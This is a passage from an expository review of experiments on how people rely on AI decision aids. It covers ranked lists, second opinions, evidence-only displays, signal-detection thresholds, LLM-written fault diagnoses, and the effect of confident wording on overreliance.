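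With 15 features that matter to the customer, and what Dong and colleagues consider plausible levels of effort for describing and searching, the best list has 15 items. (The exponent they print for this example, 0.15, would give nine.) If the assistant samples products that the customer might like, the customer often does best to give a partial description and choose from a list of several products. If the assistant can weight its recommendations towards the description optimally, and there are many features, the customer does best to rely entirely on describing or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort.

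The model uses no data from real customers, and two of its assumptions favour long lists. The first is that search effort rises with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 20 items to 40 adds no more effort than going from two to four. The second is that the customer always recognises the best item, which someone choosing a diagnosis often can't do. The physicians in the sepsis trial who found conflicting options uncomfortable had lists of only two or three.

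The best list is considerably shorter once we allow for people's mistakes. Suppose that people who see the three listed causes of the ambiguous fault choose correctly 60% of the time. The faulty sensor, a fourth possible cause, has a 7% probability. If adding it to the list lets people recognise it in 40% of the cases where it is the true cause, which they would otherwise get wrong, they gain 0.07 × 0.4 = 2.8 percentage points. But if adding it also leads them to abandon one in twenty of their right answers, they lose 0.05 × 60 = 3 points, so they do slightly worse with the longer list. Another piece of evidence, such as a pressure reading that separates a leaking pipe from a failing pump, could easily help them more than a fourth cause.

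## Second opinions, and aids that show evidence but recommend nothing

A longer list of answers doesn't help people choose among them. Some designers have instead kept a single recommendation and added something to weigh against it, such as reasons for the runner-up or another adviser's answer. Others have removed the recommendation and shown only the evidence.

### Reasons for the runner-up

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to test whether explaining a second answer helps. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 four-option questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the machine was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions.

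Everyone who had help saw the machine's answer and its confidence. One group also saw an explanation of the top answer, which for reviews meant that the words supporting it were highlighted. Another group saw explanations of the top two answers, so if a review began with praise and ended with complaints, they saw both highlighted.

Explaining two answers instead of one made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks (*p* = 0.40, 0.42 and 0.68). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the machine's answer and confidence. People shown just the answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the machine.

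On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the machine's top answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. A pilot study had suggested that explaining both answers would weaken this effect, so the researchers also tested a version that explained the runner-up as well, but only when the machine was relatively unsure. In those cases people agreed with the machine less often, but their accuracy did not rise.

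This may be because the machine was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Extra doubt could therefore correct at most seven errors, but could spoil 18 right answers. People who doubted the machine could benefit only if they then judged the review correctly themselves. The law school questions had a further difficulty, because the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, so a good argument for the runner-up was no sign that it was right.

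### A second adviser

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested a second opinion instead of a second explanation. In the first of their three experiments, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from a machine that judged 15 of them correctly. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's answer, given without the machine's help. The researchers selected these advisers by how often they had agreed with the machine, which was about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

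Second opinions made people less likely to follow the machine, whether it was right or wrong. With the advisers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. But the machine was wrong in only five of the 20 reviews, so the first change raised overall accuracy by 0.25 × 12.0 = 3.0 points and the second lowered it by 0.75 × 6.1 = 4.6. The net loss of 1.6 points was too small to distinguish from chance. If the same two changes occurred with other machines, the second opinion would raise accuracy only where the machine was right less than about 66% of the time.

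These were not very good second opinions. Judging by the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report, even the advisers who agreed most often were right only about 72% of the time. Those who agreed least were right about 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. When one of them disagreed with the machine, the machine was still right in 74% of cases, almost the same as its overall 75%. Their disagreement was therefore almost no evidence that the machine was wrong, yet people who saw these advisers reduced their reliance on the machine the most. An adviser with real expertise might have been more useful.

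The participants also had little judgement of their own to contribute, because few can have read the reviews properly. Each review was at least 280 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review.

In the second experiment, 516 people saw second opinions that the researchers attributed either to another worker or to another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without them. The opinions were the same under both labels, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with a real second model, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

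Much of the harm came from advisers who disagreed when the machine was right, so in a third experiment Lu and colleagues let some of the 336 participants choose when to see the second opinion by pressing a button. Only about a third of those with the button ever pressed it. Across everyone who had it, underreliance still rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

The researchers paired each of 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once, and whose advisers usually agreed with the machine, with a similar person who had no access to second opinions. Encouragingly, overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and underreliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be chance. Underreliance did rise among the 44 people who asked and whose advisers usually disagreed with the machine.

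Lu and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis. An obvious weakness is that they matched people on characteristics such as age, education and performance on a short reasoning test, but not on how much they doubted the machine. People who press the button may already be more inclined to question a recommendation.

The 31 people were also not much better than chance at knowing when to ask for a second opinion. They requested one on 51% of the reviews that the machine got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In a control room, an operator who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis would have no reason to ask for one.

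### Comparing the recommendation with what people would have chosen

A machine can also predict the answer a person is likely to favour and explain why its own is better. Researchers call this a *contrastive explanation*. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested it with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for each of several invented characters. One character was a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The machine suggested Pilates, noted that many people would choose resistance training, and explained that Pilates would improve her flexibility more.

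Of three other groups, one got no help, one saw an ordinary explanation that mentioned only the recommended exercise, and one saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise. A fifth group answered first and then saw their answer compared with the machine's. The machine was right 71.4% of the time, and unaided people about 30%.

Overreliance was 58% with the ordinary explanation, 58% with the contrastive one and 59% when people had answered first. The last figure is surprising because earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were more persuasive here because they gave reasons directly against what the person had just chosen.

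Their experiment was a poor test of whether showing an alternative helps people reject a wrong recommendation. Whenever the machine was wrong, the researchers made it recommend the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose and compare it with an even worse one, so switching to the alternative could not correct the error. In the group shown a random exercise instead, the alternative would have been right about one time in six, and overreliance was 54%, not significantly lower. These percentages also include people who would have chosen the same wrong exercise without help, since the researchers had picked it for its popularity.

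Contrastive explanations did help people learn. When tested without the machine at the end of the session, people who had seen them got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after no help. Someone who understands the task better may eventually catch more of the machine's errors, but the researchers did not test whether the learning lasted.

### Evidence for and against the user's own ideas

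A contrastive explanation discusses the alternative only to explain why it is worse. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues this is the wrong kind of help and illustrates why with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

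The vote is weak evidence about what would work in practice. Miller himself cites an experiment in which people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

He calls his proposal *evaluative AI*. The machine may narrow the possible answers to a plausible few, but it does not recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis, the machine shows the evidence for and against it, and the user can then examine another or compare any two.

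His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, of which the machine highlights three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees which features support that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and which count against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The US Navy's experimental display for identifying aircraft gave officers similar lists.

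Miller draws on Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Trainees who settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. If this holds more generally, a machine would help most by showing evidence against the answer a person already favours, and a list of other answers might help less.

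The drawback of letting users choose the hypothesis is that they can't ask about a cause that hasn't occurred to them. The operators at Three Mile Island who never connected the water in the sump with the relief valve would not have asked for evidence that the valve was open. Miller's design could have helped them only if "relief valve open" was among the causes the machine highlighted.

Miller acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence, as many already ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more mental effort. He intends the design for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. For decisions made in large numbers, he accepts that recommendations may work best.

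### How to measure an evidence threshold

An aid can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to measure this when people must answer yes or no, for example to the question of whether a machine has a fault. The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real faults that a person reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of fault-free cases in which the person reports a fault anyway. Then

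*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(84%) is about 1. The first measure, *d′*, is *sensitivity*, or how well the person can tell whether a fault is present. The second, *c*, is the evidence threshold. At zero, the person favors neither reporting a fault nor reporting none, and at higher values they need more evidence to report one.

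Consider two operators who each examine 100 machines with a fault and 100 without.

| | Strict operator | Lenient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False reports | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| *Z*(*H*) | 0.524 | 0.842 |
| *Z*(*F*) | −0.842 | −0.524 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.366 | 1.366 |
| Evidence threshold, *c* | 0.159 | −0.159 |
| Right answers | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

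The operators are equally accurate and equally good at recognising a fault, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no difference. But the strict operator misses ten more faults than the lenient one and makes ten fewer false reports.

### Do recommendations lower the threshold?

Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence alone in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles that stood in for a forensic investigation. Each puzzle had 16 words, some of them misleading, and people decided whether a given theme was present. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The machine's answers, which the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4, were right 70% of the time.

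The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five designs. In their statistical model, the threshold was 1.16 for people without help, and the table shows how much each kind of help changed it.

| What people had | Change in threshold, *c* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
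| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly among the five groups. People shown only the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people shown only a recommendation.

The tools for exploring alternatives did not bring the threshold back up. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to offset a recommendation's influence by inviting people to look further. It also fits the experiment in which airline pilots compared several routes and still chose the computer's poor one.

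Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations make people accept weaker evidence, which they call a hidden bias because accuracy scores don't reveal it. Accuracy scores can indeed miss such a shift, but it's unclear whether the shift does any harm, because the people without help were already very strict about evidence.

A person with a sensitivity of 1 (an invented but plausible value) and a threshold of 1.16 would recognise only about 25 of every 100 themes that were present, and would wrongly accept about 5 of every 100 that were not. Lowering the threshold by 0.19, as the bare recommendation did, would raise these figures to about 32 and 7. If themes are present half the time, this is an improvement unless a false positive is about three or more times as bad as a miss.

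In police work, a false positive may well be worse than a miss, since a wrongful match can put an innocent person in jail. But for an operator deciding whether a reactor is leaking, a miss is far worse, so it would be dangerous for an aid to leave a threshold of 1.16 unchanged.

It is also not certain that people came to accept weaker evidence. A recommendation from a machine that is right 70% of the time is itself evidence, and people could sensibly give it some weight. They may also have copied it sometimes. Suppose the person in the example copies the machine in one case out of ten and weighs the words in the puzzle as before in the rest. If the machine recognises 70% of the themes that are present and wrongly accepts 30% of those that are not, the person's measured threshold falls by about 0.17, which is nearly the whole effect of the bare recommendation.

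The finding about evidence alone is weaker than it looks in the table. The standard error was 0.06, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03. That range includes the effect of the bare recommendation. Benk and Miller report no direct test between these two designs, and the difference of 0.10 between them could be due to chance. The gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much larger and probably real. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explained recommendations lower people's thresholds more strongly than it supports the claim that evidence alone leaves them unchanged.

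Benk and Miller also say that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people, and professionals might respond differently. Some participants knew more than others about this kind of task. Knowing more did not predict a person's threshold, but that doesn't establish whether it protected anyone from the effect of a recommendation.

### Evidence for every possible answer

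An earlier test of Miller's proposal found a clearer benefit. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people online to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. A program calculated how strongly each feature supported each answer. For a piece of evidence *x* and a hypothesis *h*, this *weight of evidence* is

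log [*P*(*x* if *h* is true) / *P*(*x* if *h* is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Evidence that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has a weight of zero. At Three Mile Island, for example, the drain pipe already ran hot, so a reading near 200°F was likely whether the relief valve was open or shut, and its weight was close to zero. A reading of 285°F would have had a much higher weight.

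Le and colleagues compared three displays, which differed in what evidence they included and whether they gave the program's answer.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| The evidence about all three answers, with no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

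Hiding the answer but still showing evidence about it worked badly. In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing, and those who didn't know which answer the evidence referred to often ignored it. People who saw evidence about all three prices used it more, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. In the main experiment, people who saw evidence about all three also did better on a score that penalises being confident and wrong. They took about 18 minutes in total, the same as people with a recommendation, so the long decision times in Benk and Miller's experiment may not be typical.

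The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, which made reducing overreliance unusually valuable. Compared with showing the recommendation, showing all the evidence reduced overreliance by 20.6 points and raised underreliance by 6.6. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, these changes would raise accuracy only with a program that was right less than about 76% of the time. The real limit is lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

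Removing the recommendation doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. The price was high, but everyone who saw this display in the follow-up chose medium. When nearly all the evidence on the screen supports one answer, people can tell what the machine would have recommended, and they may follow it just as readily.

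Experts in a hurry may have more use for a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems. Each had limited time to decide whether 12 simulated patients with serious injuries needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no aid for some patients, a display that organised the important information for others, and the same display with a recommendation at the end for the rest.

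The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when shown both the information and a recommendation than with no aid, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong. Information alone did not help significantly. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

Many of the clinicians had begun to form a decision while the information was still arriving, and could then use the recommendation to check it. This arrangement is a reasonable compromise between Bluster and Prudence. It would be harder to manage in a real emergency, because new information keeps coming in and there is no obvious moment to show the recommendation. Some clinicians liked having a check on their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

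### When the machine is better than its user

If a machine is much more accurate than the person using it, asking that person to weigh the evidence can add mistakes. Bansal and colleagues list earlier experiments in which recommendations with explanations made people more accurate, but the machine alone would have done better.

| Task | People alone | People with the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
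| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

People spotting fake reviews would have gained another 12 points by following the machine every time. For them, a plain recommendation and an instruction to accept it would have worked better than any display that encouraged them to think again. On the nutrition task, people already did almost as well as the machine, so they had little to gain from following it more closely.

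Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people check a machine's answer when the effort seems worthwhile. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, because in hard mazes using the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when right answers paid more.

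Designers can therefore judge an evidence display by whether it makes checking an answer easier than working the problem out from the beginning. A switch that shows a valve's position easily meets this test. A table showing how a dozen symptoms bear on seven diagnoses may not, and people short of time might then follow whichever diagnosis has the most symptoms in its favour.

A comparison between person and machine must also use the cases where people will rely on the aid. The sepsis program, for example, outperformed doctors overall but not in the complicated cases where they most wanted advice. Its plain recommendation would have been a reasonable default for routine patients but a poor one for the rest.

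## Language models that diagnose software failures and answer questions

Engineers who keep software running now often receive alarms with a diagnosis written by a language model. The model uses logs (records of what the programs did) to identify a likely cause before any engineer has looked.

### Reports on failed tests

Westermo, a Swedish company, tests the software on its network devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search logs from several machines to find out whether the fault lies in the product, the test software or the test equipment. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write reports on two real failures. Each report gave one root cause and a confidence level, followed by the supporting log entries, reasoning, next steps, assumptions and limitations. Six practitioners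 rated the reports and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

They repeatedly said the evidence section was one of the most useful parts of the report, because it directed them to relevant log entries before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. Even a report with the wrong cause could give them somewhere to start. They found the confidence hard to interpret, which is unsurprising because nobody had calibrated it.

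The practitioners also warned that a plausible wrong cause could misdirect an investigation and keep influencing it after people had put the report aside. One said that if the report described part of the system as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". Wrong timestamps in the evidence section could also make log entries hard to find.

The practitioners suggested hiding the assumptions and limitations at first to make the reports quicker to read. But those are the sections most likely to make a reader doubt the proposed cause. They did want a low or medium confidence level to appear early, which would help only if the model gave one when it was wrong.

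These were opinions about what the reports might do. Jansson and colleagues had no independently established cause for either failure, so they could not count how often the reports were wrong or how often engineers followed a wrong one. They also did not record how engineers investigated a failure with and without a report. They ran the system 120 times to measure its cost, speed and consistency, but consistent conclusions can still be wrong.

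### One cause with a confidence label

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tests an assistant for diagnosing faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. The assistant, also called ARGUS, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate an alarm, then posts one root cause in the engineers' chat channel, with evidence, recommended fixes and a confidence label.

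In an early version, the model rated its own confidence, but the ratings were uncalibrated and varied between runs on the same fault. The researchers replaced them with a fixed rule that bases the confidence label on the share of the model's data requests that succeeded and on how many kinds of background material, such as records of similar incidents, matched the alarm. If every request succeeded and at least two kinds of material matched, the label is "Very High".

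The label therefore describes how much information the model obtained, not how likely the diagnosis is to be right. ARGUS named the root cause of all ten faults that the researchers deliberately caused, although the final scores counted two diagnoses as only partly correct. Under the published rule, seven of the diagnoses would be labelled "Very High" and three "High". Both partly correct diagnoses are among the seven, so all three labelled "High" were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to measure calibration, but they show that a model can get all the data it asks for and still miss part of the problem.

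Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the confidence label useful and three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One worried that if high confidence appeared too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed allowing gaps in the evidence to lower the label, but allowing nothing to raise it above what the evidence supported.

In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download the packaged copy of a program. A clean-up rule in another system had deleted the package, but ARGUS had no access to that system, and its report did not indicate that the explanation was incomplete. Another engineer described skipping the usual Kubernetes checks once ARGUS had named a missing package and going straight to the other system, which was a more useful place to look.

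The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults and two to five minutes on routine ones. Nobody timed them or recorded which explanations they considered, so the study can't show whether the label made anyone stop looking too soon.

### Several hypotheses from separate analysts

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks possible causes of failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation usually starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a brief written report, which may include a guess about the cause. In early trials, a single AI agent tended to adopt the reporter's guess or settle on the first plausible explanation.

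The researchers therefore removed the guess from the description of the symptoms and gave it to one analyst, a separate session of the model that looked for evidence for and against it. The other analysts, which did not receive the guess, worked in parallel with different methods, such as building a fault tree or tracing the code. They had to list evidence against each hypothesis or state that they found none. The system then merged similar hypotheses and ranked them, partly by how many analysts had reached each one.

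Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents with known fixes. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and also had to return three hypotheses. The top three hypotheses from the system's separate analysts named the faulty file in 10 incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. For the first hypothesis alone, the figures were 8 and 6. A difference of two incidents could easily be chance. The separate analysts cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

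In one incident, a list of hypotheses offered no real alternative. A truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, had driven onto it. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control. The single agent's three hypotheses all assumed this theory, and none identified the faulty code. An analyst that had not seen the theory found that the truck had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its detection of undrivable ground and removed the edge from its model of its surroundings. But the system ranked this hypothesis only third, because no other analyst had found it.

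Ignoring reporters' guesses would also have been a mistake, because in another incident only the analyst assigned to the reporter's guess produced a hypothesis that both of the study's human experts considered fully correct.

Agreement between analysts is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that agreement between the two Patriot batteries was. All the analysts used the same model and started from the same summary of the recording. They could look up further details, but if a cause left no obvious anomaly, the summary might omit it and the analysts might all miss it.

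The two experts, both engineers on the driving software, could see the actual fix when they rated the hypotheses. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine incidents, and the other in four. In two of those four, the first hypothesis the stricter engineer accepted was second or third on the list, so someone who stopped at the top answer would have missed it. An engineer in the middle of an investigation doesn't have the fix to compare with, and would presumably find it harder to recognise the right hypothesis.

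The timeline of events the system extracted from each recording was useful even when its hypotheses were wrong. Both experts judged that the timeline narrowed the search to the right area or better in eight incidents, including two where neither accepted any hypothesis. This fits the Westermo practitioners' preference for evidence, but the experts already knew the fix, which may have made the relevant events look more obvious.

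None of the three evaluations measured how engineers searched after reading a diagnosis. Seegers and colleagues compared several analysts with one, but both setups returned three hypotheses, and nobody used either in a live investigation. It remains unknown whether engineers who see three possible causes catch more of the model's mistakes than those who see one.

### When the model stops looking

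The concern about early commitment came partly from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, in which Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 300 faults in two cloud software systems. They ran 48,000 diagnoses, varying the model, how it worked and how they presented the information. Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses.

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of mistake. One was *anchoring*, committing to a hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. GPT-5 was told to mark anchoring when a model could have explored but gave fewer than two reasonable alternatives.

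Llama 3.2 and Command R+ were more prone to anchoring and similar mistakes than the Qwen models. When anchoring was present, the share of correct diagnoses was lower by at least 15 percentage points, and by at least 45% in relative terms.

Anchoring may not have caused the whole difference, because difficult faults could lead models both to anchor and to answer wrongly. GPT-5's instructions also mention the correct answer as "context only", so its input apparently included that answer. This could have made GPT-5 more likely to report flaws in the reasoning behind wrong diagnoses.

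Asking for three hypotheses did not guarantee a wide search. Qwen 3 (32B), the model most often right overall, did best on the simpler system when it received all the information at once. Its first hypothesis then had the right location and type of fault in 31% of cases, and at least one of the three did in 36%. So when the first hypothesis was wrong, the second or third was right only about 7% of the time. The equivalent figure was 70% to 83% in the tasks that Cresswell and colleagues used to test prediction sets.

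The list was somewhat better at locating the fault. The first hypothesis named the right location in 36% of cases, and at least one of the three did in 52%, so the extra two included the right location in 25% of the cases the first one missed. But there were only ten possible locations, and choosing two of the other nine at random would have included it in 22% of those cases. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often "reach" for a second and third hypothesis because the task requires them. An engineer reading such a list might think the model had compared three serious possibilities when it had investigated only one.

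Giving the models more information sometimes narrowed their search. They often did better without the alerts about calls between programs. With those alerts, their reasoning centred on which program had called which and gave too little weight to other connections, such as which programs shared a computer. This resembles attentional tunnelling in people.

All six models had freely downloadable weights and were much weaker than today's best, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current systems perform. The tendency to fixate has not disappeared, though. Volvo's single agent based all three of its hypotheses on the reporter's guess.

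### Asking a model instead of searching

People can ask a language model an ordinary question instead of searching for the answer themselves. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 90 online workers to a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The workers imagined running a delivery service and chose between two cars in each of five tasks. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

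In the fifth task, the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the car with the most space appear to have the least.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
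| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The model saved time without reducing accuracy in the first four tasks. In the fifth, people's choices depended almost entirely on whether the model had given them the right figures. Of the model's 51 users, 30 asked it a single question. Of those 30, all 23 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all seven who received a right answer chose the right one.

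The 11 people who asked four or more questions all chose correctly, but the model had answered all their questions correctly, so their choices don't show that they checked its work. No one who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was suspiciously small for a large car. People rated the two tools as about equally reliable.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that the researchers had set the tool to give the same response to identical queries. Repeating the question would therefore not necessarily have helped, and a useful check had to use different wording or another source.

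### Marking the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a model that could show its figures in red if it assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and in green if the probability was higher. One group saw both colours, one saw only the red, and one saw no colours. The model again tended to err on the last of three tasks.

In that task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw only red. With only two cars, people already knew the alternative, but the highlighting showed them which figure to check.

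People's follow-up questions suggest that this is why the highlighting worked. Of the 19 people without colours who began by asking for the whole comparison, only two asked a useful follow-up question, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. With colours, five of 24 asked one in the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 asked one in the third, where it was often wrong. Highlighting led to some unnecessary checks but many more useful ones.

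The test favoured highlighting because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query in the third task. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and any further question was likely to return the right figure. The same design would mark an error in green if the model assigned it high confidence. Even in this test, more than 40% of the people who had highlighting chose the wrong car.

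Asking the same model again can also strengthen a mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. One pattern associated with overreliance was hesitating over an answer, asking the chatbot follow-up questions and then accepting the error anyway. Overreliance was also associated with copying large sections and skipping the task's instructions at the start. These are correlations, so forcing people to read the instructions might not help them catch more errors. But counting follow-up questions is a poor way to measure independent checking.

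In web searches, people seem to click less when they see an AI summary. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source inside the summary on only 1%. However, Google doesn't show summaries at random, and the questions that produce them may need less further reading. We also can't tell from these figures whether the people who stopped had received a correct answer.

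### Confident words

Most chatbot answers contain no coloured figures, so people have to judge confidence from the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants read difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. They said whether they would rely on the response or look up the answer.

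People chose to rely on answers worded with strong certainty 65% of the time on average, with rates of 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more often on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is", so removing words like "definitely" would not necessarily prompt them to check.

Whether people should rely on confident wording depends on how often confidently worded answers are wrong. On a separate set of English exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the answers it worded with strong certainty. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong in 38% of such answers. If looking up an answer always exposed an error, it would be worth doing for GPT-4o when a mistake was at least nine times as bad as the trouble of checking, and for the Llama model when a mistake was at least about 2.6 times as bad. People could not tell from the wording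 which model they were using.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that a person will rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying the two rates. For GPT-4o in English, the estimate is 66% of 11%, or about 7.5% of its confidently worded answers. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the exam questions differed from the geography questions, and people who see a whole answer may recognise that it is wrong.

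Adding cautious words does not automatically solve the problem. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Both Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful, so their wording gave people almost no help deciding what to check.

### Arguments for and against a claim

A model can also present the case against its own answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. They asked 80 online workers to judge factual claims with help from search results or ChatGPT's explanations. Workers were faster with the explanations and similarly accurate, but they tended to follow explanations that were wrong.

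The researchers then had ChatGPT explain why each claim might be true and why it might be false. Seeing both sides reduced overreliance, but people were not significantly more accurate than those who used search results. Giving people explanations as well as search results was no better than giving them search results alone.

One likely reason is that people saw plausible arguments for both the right and wrong answers, as they did with the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

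### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, says Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty", which means acknowledging when it doesn't know something and avoiding expressing more or less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should offer "balanced perspectives where relevant", which leaves Claude to judge when an alternative is worth mentioning.

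In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including "honesty and transparency". A 2025 edition was more specific about uncertainty. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages needless hedging, which could lead people to check answers that are right.

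None of the studies described here tested whether models follow the aims set in these documents. The closest measurements are mixed. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but was still wrong in more than a tenth of its most confident English answers. It also predates both 2026 documents. In the early version of ARGUS, the model's ratings of its own confidence were too inconsistent to use.

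A well-calibrated model would not be enough if the software around it changed or hid what it expressed. Engineers using the later version of ARGUS saw a label based on how much data it had retrieved, not the model's own confidence. At Westermo, the report included the model's assumptions and limitations, but the practitioners suggested hiding them until someone asked for them.
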